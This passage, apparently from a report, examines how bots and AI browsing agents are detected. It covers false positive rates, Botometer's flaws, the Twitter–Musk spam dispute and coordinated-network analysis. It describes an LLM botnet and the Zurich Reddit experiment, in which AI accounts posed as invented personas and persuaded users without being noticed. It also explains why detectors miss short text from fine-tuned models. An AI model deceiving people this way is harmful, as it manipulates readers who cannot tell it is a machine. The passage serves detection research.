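The actual false-positive rate may be far lower than 2.7%, the highest value that fits the result. But at 2.7%, on a site where 1% of sessions come from agents, only about 27% of flags would be correct, even if the detector caught every agent.

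The rule also assumes the sessions are independent, and these weren't. They came from 56 students, who each did three tasks three times. (That makes 504 sessions, and the paper doesn't explain the other 42.) If the detector misclassifies a student's typing once, it will probably do so again, so nine sessions from one student are much weaker evidence than one session each from nine students.

The same students may also have been in both the training and the test data. Wang and colleagues don't say that they kept each student's sessions together when they made the split. If they divided the sessions at random, nearly nine in ten students would have had sessions on both sides, and the test would mostly have shown that FP-Agent recognises people it has already seen. A live site mostly needs it to recognise strangers. Keeping each student's sessions together would have left about 11 students for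 testing, which is too few to establish a low rate:

| Independent tests without an error | Highest plausible false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 56 | 5.2% |
| 109 | 2.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 27,000 | 0.011% |

The top row corresponds to Xu and Li's test on four new people. The bottom row is roughly what a site would need to be confident that nine in ten flags are right at a base rate of 0.1%.

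Live traffic could supply numbers that large, but someone would have to know which visitors were human. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) reports block rates of 7% to 15% from the researchers' own automated visits to 10,000 websites. Most of those blocks were correct because the visits were automated, so the rates are not false positive rates. The researchers name a comparison with human browsing as a next step. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives matching figures but attributes them to detection systems "misfiring on real traffic".

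### How live visitors differ from test visitors

Wang and colleagues ran the local agents on only three computers (a Mac, a Windows laptop and a Linux desktop) and gave every agent the same prompt for each task, over more than 300 trials. The shopping prompt specified the search term, the price filter to click, the number of results to add to the cart and when to stop. The flight prompt included the seat number. An agent following such detailed instructions takes much the same path every time, so the sessions in the test data closely resembled those in the training data. By contrast, someone who asks an agent to "find me a decent keyboard" lets it decide how long to browse and what to compare.

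A detector can also fail when an agent is updated. The researchers could keep Skyvern and Browser Use on one version because both are open source, but they had no control over the versions of the commercial agents. ChatGPT Agent produced seven different browser fingerprints during the study, probably because OpenAI was updating it. A detector trained only on the first fingerprint might have missed the later ones.

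The human sample was also narrow. All 56 participants were undergraduates at one university, and the paper doesn't say whether any used assistive software. The classifier's two most important behavioural features were the presence of a paste event and the curve of the mouse's path. Someone who can't use a mouse may navigate by keyboard and leave no path, and someone who uses dictation software may enter a whole phrase at once, so both would share traits with the agents.

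If 1% of a site's visitors used such software and the detector flagged them all, they would add a percentage point to the false positive rate, as many false alarms as in the example of a million sessions. A sample of 56 students would more likely than not include nobody from this group, so the test could easily miss the problem. The same people would also be stopped on every visit, which an average false positive rate doesn't show.

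A person and an agent sometimes share a session, as in the shopping sessions that Lee and Elmore describe. Every session in Wang and colleagues' data had a single label, so their scores don't show how FP-Agent would handle a session with a person's mouse movements and an agent's pasted text. The right label for such a session is also unclear. A shop investigating a disputed payment needs to know who completed the checkout, while an advertiser may care more about who looked at the products.

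A site could run the detector on each part of a session separately, but a part might be shorter than the minute or so of data FP-Agent needed to reach its best score.

### Correcting a raw count

A site that only wants to know how many agents visit it doesn't have to work out which flags are right. It can correct the total if it knows the detector's error rates. The formula uses sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. The flagged sessions are a mixture of agents the detector caught and people it flagged by mistake:

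flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 2% of a site's sessions. The answer depends heavily on the specificity:

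| Specificity | Estimated true share of agents |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 1.1% |
| 98% | 0% |
| 97% | Below zero |

At 98%, false alarms alone would account for every flag. An estimated share below zero is impossible, so getting one means that at least one of the assumed error rates is wrong for this traffic or that the sample is too small. Wang and colleagues' test of FP-Agent is consistent with any false positive rate from zero to 2.7%, so if FP-Agent flagged 2% of a site's sessions, the true share of agents could be anywhere from zero to 2%.

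Comparisons over time can be more reliable than the totals, because a constant false positive rate adds nearly the same amount to each count. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, a rise of one percentage point in the flagged share means a rise of about 1.1 points in the true share. These comparisons only work if the detector and the kinds of people and agents in the traffic stay the same.

### Why the 2026 estimates of bot traffic disagree

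Detector errors matter less when estimating total traffic from bots of all kinds, because bots are so common. If a detector with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 57.4% of requests, the corrected share is about 63%, a modest change. Published estimates disagree mostly because companies count different things.

The 57.4% figure comes from Cloudflare. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced in June 2026 that bots had overtaken people online and called the data "a bit messy", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026). The headline figure in Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview* is the share of requests for HTML pages, the documents that hold a page's text and structure, and excludes requests for images, scripts and everything else a page loads.

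Cloudflare also publishes a figure for all requests, most of which still come from people. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) puts the bot share at 34.8% for June and 35.5% for July to September. This share is lower than the bot share of HTML requests because a person's browser usually loads a page's images and scripts, while many bots take only the text. The two June figures are consistent if people make about 2.5 times as many total requests per HTML page as bots do.

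Mixing the two measures can create a false trend. FlowingData's *bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) reported Prince's announcement and added that bots had made up 30% of traffic only nine months earlier. That matches Cloudflare's figure for all requests in the third quarter of 2025. On the all-requests measure, the bot share rose by about five points, but comparing 30% with 57% makes it seem to have nearly doubled.

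Cloudflare also blurs the distinction in *The Internet has a second audience* (September 30, 2026), where it says that more than half the traffic reaching sites on its network is automated. This is true of HTML pages but not of requests overall.

Either measure also depends on the cut-off Cloudflare uses to separate bots from people. Cloudflare scores each request, and its *Bot classes* defines scores from 1 to 29 as likely automated and 30 to 99 as likely human. A higher cut-off would produce a higher bot share from the same traffic. The definition doesn't include error rates, so an outsider can't apply the correction formula.

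Prince said that bots had passed people for the first time, which is doubtful even for HTML pages. According to VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data*, Cloudflare's own review of 2025 showed non-AI bots ahead of people at the start of that year. SiliconANGLE's article attributes the whole 57.4% to AI agents, but the figure covers all bots. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, Rynne Whitnah, a technical lead at the company, says much of this traffic is probably scrapers and search indexing.

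Thales (2026) reports that bots made up 53% of the web traffic it observed in 2025, and counts three-quarters of that as bad bots. Stu Solomon of HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots and fraud, says in MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* that about half the online traffic the company sees is automated. Companies buy this kind of protection because bots trouble them, so their sites may well attract more bots than average.

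Known Agents gives 35%, but describes it as visits from "bots vs. humans". If that means 35 bot visits for every 100 human ones, bots make up only 26% of visits. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome publishes a count of AI traffic rather than a share of all traffic.

| Estimate | What it counts | On whose sites | What the company sells |
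|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare: 57.4%, June 2026 | Requests for HTML pages | Sites on its network | Bot blocking and charging |
| Cloudflare, from TechnologyChecker: 35.5%, July–September 2026 | All requests | Sites on its network | Bot blocking and charging |
| Thales: 53%, 2025 | Web traffic it observes | Mainly sites it protects | Bot protection |
| HUMAN, from MediaPost: about 50%, 2025 | Online traffic it observes | Its customers' sites | Bot and fraud protection |
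| Known Agents: 35%, 2026 | Visits | More than 5,000 sites that use its tools | Bot tracking |
| DataDome, from Pogorelec: nearly 25 billion, July–September 2026 | Requests from AI bots of all kinds | Sites on its network | Bot protection |

All of these companies benefit if site owners worry about bots, so they have a reason to put the most alarming measure in the headline, even if their numbers are right. Each company's percentages cover only the part of the internet it sees, not the whole.

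### How much of it comes from browsing agents

DataDome calls its 25 billion requests "AI agent" traffic, but two of Meta's crawlers made half of them. Requests from agentic browsers in September equaled only about 0.7% of the quarter's monthly average for this traffic. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) reports that traffic from AI agents and agentic browsers grew by 7,851% in a year, or about 80-fold. But it started from almost nothing and was still only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025.

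Solomon told MediaPost that about 2% of the online traffic HUMAN observed was agentic. His figure would match the report's only if nearly all online traffic were AI-driven, so he was probably quoting agentic traffic's share of AI traffic. Wang and colleagues make a similar mistake. They cite one Cloudflare post for a figure of 38.7%, describing it first as the share of leading websites that AI bots visited and then as the share of web traffic that came from AI bots.

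The base rate depends heavily on the denominator, as a rough calculation shows. AI bots made 4.2% of HTML page requests in 2025, according to VPNCentral's account of Cloudflare's review, though Wang and colleagues take a figure of 8.7% from the same review. If 1.7% of that AI bot traffic was agentic, browsing agents made between 0.07% and 0.15% of page requests. Two-thirds of the flags from the detector in the first example would be right at a base rate of 2%, which is close to agents' share of AI bot traffic, but only 9% would be right at 0.1%, which is close to their share of all page requests.

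This estimate combines data from two companies, counts requests instead of sessions and includes only the agents that HUMAN recognised. It is also a year old, and DataDome's count of requests from agentic browsers rose nearly fivefold between August and September 2026. The base rate on any one site could be very different. Nearly half of the agentic traffic in HUMAN's data went to shops, so a shop should expect more agents than most sites.

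### When the count changes but the traffic doesn't

Some of the reported growth in AI traffic may come from better detection. Thales says the number of AI-driven requests it blocked rose from 2 million to 25 million a day, but adds in a footnote that it expanded its coverage of AI bots in 2025. It doesn't say how much of the rise this explains. The company also warns that it counts only AI traffic that identifies itself or triggers its defences, and thinks much more goes unrecognised.

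A fall in the number of requests detected from an agent can be just as hard to interpret. Pogorelec reports that DataDome's count of requests from Comet dropped by 65% between July and September 2026. People may have stopped using Comet, or an update may have made it harder for DataDome to recognise.

TechnologyChecker found several sudden changes in Cloudflare's data. Anthropic's share of requests from verified bots jumped from under 2.6% in May to 12.7% in June, probably because Cloudflare had started verifying Claude-User as Anthropic's. Cloudflare later changed how it classified the purpose of past crawls, which raised the August share for AI training from 40% to 48% even though the crawling hadn't changed.

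The overall bot share rose by about two percentage points on September 24, with similar rises in the United States, Germany and Singapore on the same day. TechnologyChecker thinks Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated, since bots in unrelated countries are unlikely to have changed their behaviour together. If so, Cloudflare may have started catching bots it had been missing or flagging more people as bots, and the published percentages would look the same either way.

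## Finding automated accounts on social platforms

Researchers faced the same problems on social platforms years before AI agents appeared, and they had less evidence. An outside observer can see an account's profile, posts and links to other accounts, but not the technical traces that a website's owner can record.

Most social scientists who studied bots on Twitter (now X) relied on Botometer, a free tool from Indiana University. It opened in May 2014 under another name, and Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016), in *BotOrNot*, reported that it had handled more than a million requests. By 2022 it was handling about 250,000 a day. The bots it looked for were mostly scripts rather than AI agents. But several teams have checked its results, so its record shows how a detector with excellent test scores can perform in real use.

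### How a bot score is built

Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022), in *Botometer 101*, explain how the tool's fourth version worked:

1. The developers gathered accounts that someone had already labelled as bots or humans. They used 14 datasets. In some, people had looked at each profile and decided. In others, the label came from how the researchers found the account: fake followers bought from a vendor counted as bots, and celebrities counted as humans.
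2. For each account, Botometer fetched the 200 most recent tweets and other people's tweets that mentioned it. It turned these into more than 1,000 features, such as the account's age, the length of its name and the number of adjectives it used.
3. The developers trained a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features and then votes "bot" or "human". The account's score is the share of trees that vote "bot", from 0 to 1.
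4. A researcher who wanted to count bots chose a threshold and treated every account above it as a bot.

The first step is the weakest, because there is no agreed definition of a social bot. Some accounts mix automation with human posting, and *Botometer 101* says that even experienced researchers can't easily classify them. The training data was also lopsided, with nearly half of its bots coming from a single dataset of spam accounts.

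The fourth version of Botometer used several forests because a spammer and a fake follower have little in common. Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, trained one general forest on all the data and a specialised one for each type of bot. The general forest gives a bot score s₀, so 1 − s₀ measures how human the account looks. Botometer compares that number with the specialised forests' scores and picks the highest. For example, if s₀ is 0.3, the account scores 0.7 for looking human. If the spam forest gives 0.8 and the fake-follower forest gives 0.2, the spam score is the highest, so the account gets a high score overall.

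A score of 0.7 means that 70% of the trees classified the account as a bot, but users often read it as a 70% chance that the account was a bot. Botometer later added a separate probability, which combined the score with an assumption that 15% of accounts are bots. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) points out that this 15% came from an earlier version of Botometer, whose results nobody had checked by hand.

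The score threshold for counting an account as a bot mattered just as much, and published studies used values from 0.43 to 0.8. In *Botometer 101*, Yang, Ferrara and Menczer collected 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies and 2,000 about Apple's shares. Apple had the smallest share of tweets from likely bots with a threshold of 0.5, but the largest with 0.7. Many accounts that tweeted about the cryptocurrencies scored around 0.6, so they counted as bots only under the lower threshold.

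### Testing Botometer on politicians

Botometer's fourth version had an AUROC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect, on accounts like those in its training data. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested the previous version on accounts that should have been easy to classify. The human accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and many of the bots openly said they were bots. They also included a dataset labelled by Botometer's developers. They requested scores for all the accounts every day for three months in 2019 and had 4,134 usable accounts at the end.

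Botometer's AUROC was 0.85 overall, but it ranged from 0.93 for the American politicians and a set of mostly English-language bots to 0.76 for German politicians and German bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the data so that bots made up 15% of it, and applied a threshold of 0.76 from an earlier study of German politics. Precision was 59% and recall was 20%, so in a group of 1,000 accounts with 150 bots, Botometer would flag about 30 bots and 21 people, and miss the other 120 bots. When the humans were all German politicians, precision fell to 24%.

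Scores also changed from day to day, because Botometer used only recent tweets. Over the three months, 27% of the newly collected bots crossed the threshold at least once, compared with 7% of the German politicians and under 1% of the American ones. Two researchers who studied the same accounts a week apart could therefore get different lists of bots.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians Botometer had wrongly flagged and found only one with any automation, a woman whose Facebook posts also went out on Twitter. Most of the others had stopped tweeting.

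By then the developers also had a better version, which Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues tested on a combination of datasets that included some of Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's accounts. Recall rose from 77% to 86%, while precision stayed at 70%. That precision is poor for a test in which about half the accounts were bots. The new version must have flagged nearly 40% of the accounts labelled human, and if only 15% of the accounts had been bots, fewer than a third of its flags would have been right. Some of the labels may have been wrong, though, which would make the tool look worse than it was.

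### Checking flagged accounts by hand

Politicians aren't typical users, so these tests couldn't show how often Botometer was wrong in the studies that relied on it. Gallwitz and Kreil directly examined the accounts from two such studies.

The first study had reported that 9.9% of the accounts following German political parties in 2017 were social bots. The study's data hadn't been shared, so Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in May 2019 with the same Botometer threshold of 0.76. Botometer flagged 51.8% of the followers, or 270,572 accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil sorted these by score, took every 2,500th account and examined its tweets, conversations and the apps it had used. None of the 109 accounts was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer gave a near-maximum score to any new account with a single tweet.

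The second study used Botometer to find bots among accounts tweeting about vaccines, and the researchers did share their list of 197,971 flagged accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled 132 of them. Eleven no longer existed, 116 belonged to people or organisations and showed no sign of automation, and five used harmless automation, such as posting job adverts. Many of the people were doctors or health researchers tweeting under their own names. At least two accounts were on the list because they had shared a post about a sick dog that needed a blood donor.

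Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that research based on Botometer has mostly studied false positives, and that they have yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. Their samples support the first claim well for these two studies, but are weaker evidence that such bots didn't exist. By the rule of three, finding none among 109 accounts is consistent with up to about 2.7% of the flagged accounts, or around 7,000, being bots. They checked only accounts that Botometer had flagged, so they couldn't find any bots it had missed. Twitter also suspended bots when it caught them, so the eleven missing accounts may well have been more likely than the rest to be bots.

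*Botometer 101* came out six months before this paper, but it responds to similar earlier criticism. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer accuse some critics of choosing small groups of accounts with high error rates and then dismissing the whole field. That is a fair objection to some of the evidence, such as Gallwitz and Kreil's finding that Botometer misclassified 12% of Nobel laureates, who aren't representative of Twitter's users. The objection doesn't apply to the 109 party followers or the 121 vaccine accounts, which came from across the whole list of flagged accounts in each case.

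Yang, Ferrara and Menczer advise researchers to label some accounts in their own data by hand before choosing a threshold, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend much the same. The two sides disagree about what to do when that isn't possible. Botometer's developers suggest comparing the spread of scores between groups instead of counting bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against this because they found that groups with the same share of bots could have quite different spreads.

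### Datasets that one question can solve

Many other detectors reported near-perfect results on the same public datasets. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, suspected that the datasets were too easy. They trained decision trees that could ask at most four questions in a row about an account, and compared them with the best published detectors, some of which were large neural networks:

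| Dataset | Simple tree | Questions in a row | Accuracy of simple tree | Best published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | Has the account tweeted the word "earthquake"? | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| twibot-2020 | Is the account verified? | 1 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| caverlee-2011 | Uses the date the account opened, among other things | 2 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| rtbust-2019 | Uses profile details | 4 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

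The earthquake question works because of how the human accounts were collected. An earlier project on natural disasters had sent a question to people who tweeted about earthquakes. Those who answered were clearly human, so the dataset's creators reused their accounts. Every human in the dataset had therefore tweeted the word, and hardly any of the bots had. In twibot-2020, the creators started from well-known verified users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human. The simple tree did badly on rtbust-2019 partly because that dataset's creators had identified bots by when they retweeted, and Hays and colleagues didn't have that timing data.

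A detector that learns such a rule is useless on other datasets, since most people on Twitter have never mentioned an earthquake. Hays and colleagues tested this by training a random forest on nine of ten datasets and testing it on the tenth, leaving out each dataset in turn. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans that the detector classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5, and the detector scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on six of the ten datasets. Most of the four higher scores involved datasets that shared accounts with the training data or came from the same research group.

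The forests in that test used only four basic numbers, such as an account's follower count, so a detector with Botometer's thousand features might have done better. But Botometer's developers found much the same weakness. In *Social Bots*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on one dataset at a time, and these often scored low on the others. The specialised forests were supposed to help with this, but Hays and colleagues doubt that they can, because even within a type, such as spammers, a simple decision tree correctly identified an account's dataset 97% of the time. Each dataset seems to contain one kind of spammer, and a new kind may not resemble any of them.

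*Social Bots* suggests looking for groups of accounts that act together, since an account in a coordinated campaign can seem normal by itself.

### The dispute over Twitter's spam accounts

In 2022 Botometer became part of the lawsuit over Elon Musk's $44 billion deal to buy Twitter. Musk had tried to withdraw, partly on the grounds that the company had understated its number of fake accounts. Twitter estimated that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users", meaning people who logged in on a given day. Musk's side said that a third of visible accounts may have been false or spam in early July, and that the share among daily users was at least 10%. These figures were based on Botometer, a public tool, according to SFist (2022).

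The two sides were measuring different things. In its reply, reproduced in *Twitter v. Musk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022), Twitter said that Musk's data included accounts outside the daily count and left out others that belonged in it. For example, Twitter's figure included people who read the site every day but never posted, while Botometer couldn't score an account without tweets. Twitter's estimate covered only the spam that remained after it had removed more than a million accounts a day. Twitter also pointed out that Botometer had once rated Musk's own account as a likely bot.

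Musk attacked Twitter's method because reviewers looked at only 100 accounts a day. That adds up to about 9,000 a quarter, which is a large enough sample. If it was random and the true share were 5%, the estimate would usually be within half a percentage point of it. The more serious question is whether the reviewers labelled the accounts correctly, which a bigger sample wouldn't settle. Twitter itself warned investors that its estimate involved "significant judgment" and that the real number could be higher.

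The reviewers had better evidence than external researchers, who couldn't see IP addresses or phone numbers (Nieman Lab, 2022). Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, described the company's process in a series of tweets and said he didn't believe outsiders could reproduce the estimate (Fortune, 2022). He argued that private data was especially important for avoiding false positives, because an account with no photo and a string of digits in its name might look like a bot even when the company could see signs of a real person behind it. Gallwitz and Kreil found the same sort of accounts among Botometer's mistakes.

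In *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk et al*, Musk's lawyers asked for nearly everything Twitter stored about some 200 million accounts over almost three years so they could check its count of fake accounts. The judge called the request "absurdly broad" and instead ordered Twitter to hand over the 9,000 accounts its reviewers had examined for the last quarter of 2021 and to show how it had chosen them (McCormick, 2022). Only named lawyers and data scientists could see the data. Musk bought Twitter that October, before a trial, so no court ruled on the count. *Fake accounts on social media, epistemic uncertainty* argues that platforms should have regular independent audits, so that investors and the public don't have to rely on the companies' own counts.

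### What language models changed

Older bots often repeated themselves, copied other people's posts or wrote awkwardly, and Botometer could detect this. A language model can write a different reply to every post and keep up an invented personality. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer described 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to promote suspicious websites. They found the accounts because some had mistakenly posted the chatbot's refusals, which included phrases such as "as an AI language model". Gallwitz and Kreil hadn't been able to find malicious bots of this kind a year earlier. Classifiers for AI-written text couldn't separate these accounts from human ones, so an operator who had filtered out the refusals might have gone unnoticed.

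Text detectors have improved since, but they still struggle with short posts. They look for small statistical habits, such as a preference for certain words, and a two-sentence post gives them few chances to find any. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated about 500,000 posts on 11 controversial topics. Detectors did well when the researchers assumed that the defender knew which model had written a post and could use that model. They did far worse when the researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further) on real social media posts and assumed that the defender had no access to them. People also had trouble detecting those posts. A serious operator would probably keep such a model private, so the second test is closer to what an outside researcher would face.

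Experienced readers can identify AI-generated text very accurately when the text is long. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, asked people to judge 300 non-fiction articles. The majority vote of five people who often wrote with language models was wrong about one article, while people who rarely used the models did little better than guessing. An article contains much more evidence than a social media reply, and the models in both studies are now old, so neither result shows how well people can spot posts by the models of late 2026.

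Detectors can still give a rough idea of trends. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2025), Sun, Zhang and colleagues ran a detector on posts from three platforms. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the share it attributed to AI rose from about 2% to 37% on the blogging site Medium, and from 1.3% to 2.5% on the discussion site Reddit. ChatGPT didn't exist in January 2022, so nearly all of the first Reddit figure must be false positives. If the detector kept making mistakes at that rate, they would account for about half of the second Reddit figure. The rise on Medium is far too large for such mistakes to explain.

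Even a perfect detector of AI-written text wouldn't show who or what runs an account, which is what a moderator usually wants to know. Many people ask a chatbot to translate or tidy up a post and then publish it themselves, and an AI agent can copy text that a person wrote.

### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

AI accounts can go unrecognised for months, even in a community that reads carefully. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with millions of members. Users there post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Some of the researchers' accounts claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used a second model to guess the other user's age,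 gender, ethnicity, location and politics from that person's earlier posts.

In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the accounts changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did, and that no user had raised concerns that the comments might be AI-generated. Some users may have suspected it but said nothing, because the forum's rules forbid accusing others of arguing in bad faith.

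The moderators could see only the posts, and they learned about the accounts when the researchers told them in March 2025. In April, the moderators informed the forum's members and published a list of the accounts, leaving out those that Reddit had already removed. It isn't clear from this whether Reddit recognised the removed accounts as AI or removed them for another reason, such as behaving like spam.

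A language model wrote the comments on Reddit, but the researchers said they had read each one before it was posted, so people controlled what appeared. Users were angry, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish, so their persuasion figures have not had the scrutiny of a published paper. The comments are strong evidence about what readers fail to notice, but they don't show how many similar accounts belong to people who never disclose them.

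### What data researchers can get now

Botometer was possible because Twitter once gave researchers free access to public data through its API, which lets programs request data directly. The tool was always vulnerable to changes in that access. *Social Bots* reports that in 2019 Twitter stopped supplying a field showing whether a user had turned on location sharing, so Botometer lost an important feature. Facebook wouldn't share data about individual accounts, which is one reason most research on bots is about Twitter.

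Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, after Musk took over. Many research projects stopped, including some on bots, and Botometer switched to an archive of scores based on data from before June of that year. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). These changes made it hard to test bot detectors, which researchers had criticised for a decade, while language models were making bots harder to recognise.

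Platforms can announce findings that nobody else can check. The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* describes a senior X executive who publicly blamed Beijing for a wave of spam and said how many accounts were involved. X didn't identify the accounts or explain how it had counted them. Before Musk bought the company, Twitter shared data on such operations with outside researchers, including the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which publishes The Strategist and has since lost that access.

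The European Union now requires large platforms to share more data with researchers. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines that reach more than 45 million people in the EU each month, about 10% of its population. Researchers can ask for public data, such as posts and follower counts. Since October 2025 they can also apply for non-public data, but a national regulator must approve, or "vet", them. In both cases the research must concern "systemic risks" to the EU. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that these include harm to elections, so a study of political bots could qualify.

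Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added Reddit and ChatGPT to the list in August 2026. A researcher who suspects another secret experiment on Reddit will therefore have a legal basis for requesting data about it. ChatGPT is listed as a search engine because the law has no category for AI services, and it isn't yet clear how much of its agents' activity would be covered.

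The law may not give bot researchers the data they need most. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the act nor its detailed rules define "data". Platforms tend to read the word narrowly, as anonymised totals in datasets prepared in advance. Totals could show how many accounts a platform removed, but not whether any particular account was a bot. Checking that would require records for individual accounts, ideally with the login and device data that Twitter said its own reviewers relied on. Such records are sensitive, since most would belong to real people.

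Enforcement has been slow. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the act, partly by obstructing researchers' access to public data. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to fix this, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry out the plan. That gives it until January 2027, almost four years after free access ended.

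## Linking accounts into a network and finding who runs it

Researchers who can't get login data can still compare accounts with one another, and some campaigns are visible only that way. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes more than 1,000 X accounts that spread political posts in the weeks before the US midterm elections. Each posted about once every 14 minutes, a rate a keen human user could match, but together they produced about 80 posts a minute. They amplified more than 50 invented personas that had posted only once each, so a detector that scores single accounts, as Botometer did, would have had almost no data on those personas.

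*Social Bots* recommended looking for groups instead. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a review of the field, explains that this approach assumes real users differ in what they post and when, so a group of accounts that post similar things at similar times may be coordinated.

### From shared actions to clusters

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, turned this idea into a general method. They used it to find groups of Twitter accounts in five case studies, on subjects that included US elections, the Hong Kong protests and cryptocurrency manipulation. The method needs no accounts that someone has already labelled as bots, which avoids the worst problem with Botometer's training data. Versions differ, but they generally work like this:

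1. Choose an action that accounts might share, such as posting the same link, text or image, or posting in the same minute.
2. Measure how similar each pair of accounts is. One common measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of items both accounts posted divided by the number that either posted.
3. Compare the result with what chance would produce.
4. Keep the strongest ties between accounts and drop the rest.
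5. Look for clusters, which are groups with many ties to each other and few to anyone else, and read what their members posted.

Suppose 10,000 accounts post links about an election in one week. Anna and Ben post five links each, and four are the same. Together they post six different links, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. Carla and Dev also post five each but have only two in common, so their similarity is 2/8, or 0.25.

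How surprising each number is depends on how popular the links were. Carla and Dev's two shared links lead to front-page stories, each posted by 3,000 of the 10,000 accounts. If everyone chose links independently, 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 900 accounts would post both, so their overlap is not evidence of a connection. Only 20 accounts posted each of the four links that Anna and Ben share, so the expected number posting all four by chance is 10,000 × 0.002⁴, or 0.00000016. A researcher would keep the tie between Anna and Ben and drop the one between Carla and Dev. If a dozen more accounts have equally strong ties to Anna and Ben, the group is a cluster whose posts are worth reading.

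Many studies get a similar effect by giving rare items more weight than popular ones. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) did this for 49,333 accounts, using five kinds of similarity, including hashtags, links, vocabulary and images. For each kind, the researchers kept only the strongest 0.001% of ties. They needed a strict cut-off because that many accounts form about 1.2 billion pairs, so a coincidence with odds of one in a million would still link about 1,200 pairs. But keeping a fixed percentage always leaves some ties, even in data with no campaign.

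The number of posts matters too, because two busy accounts will sometimes match by chance. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, studied channels on Telegram, a messaging app where a channel broadcasts to its subscribers. Their first attempt ranked large ordinary channels as more suspicious than the channels of test campaigns they had invented, so they divided the number of matching posts by √(n₁ × n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the total posts in each channel. Two news channels with 2,000 posts each and 100 matches would then score 0.05, while two small channels with 50 posts each and 20 matches would score 0.4.

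### Fans, activists and breaking news

The calculation for Anna and Ben assumed that people choose links independently, but they often don't. Fans of a singer may agree to post the same hashtag the minute an album comes out. A campaign group may give its supporters a message to copy, so that hundreds of real people post identical text. When news breaks, thousands of strangers share the same link within minutes. The method would correctly rule out coincidence in all these cases, but that wouldn't show whether anyone was being deceptive.

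Ordinary sharing can also be very fast. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran in 2025. About a tenth of forwards between channels happened within two minutes of the original post. On the first day of the Iran–Israel war that June, messages about the conflict rose to ten times their usual number.

To test detectors, Antonakaki and Ioannidis added invented campaigns to the real messages, so they knew which channels belonged to one. In the wartime data, they tuned a detector that compares wording so that it caught 80% of the campaign channels. It also flagged five of the eight Israeli channels and 56% of channels that collect open-source intelligence, compared with 8% of Palestinian and Arab channels. Channels that relay the same news agencies resemble one another for an innocent reason, so a platform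 that acted on such flags would silence some communities much more than others.

### The fox8 network

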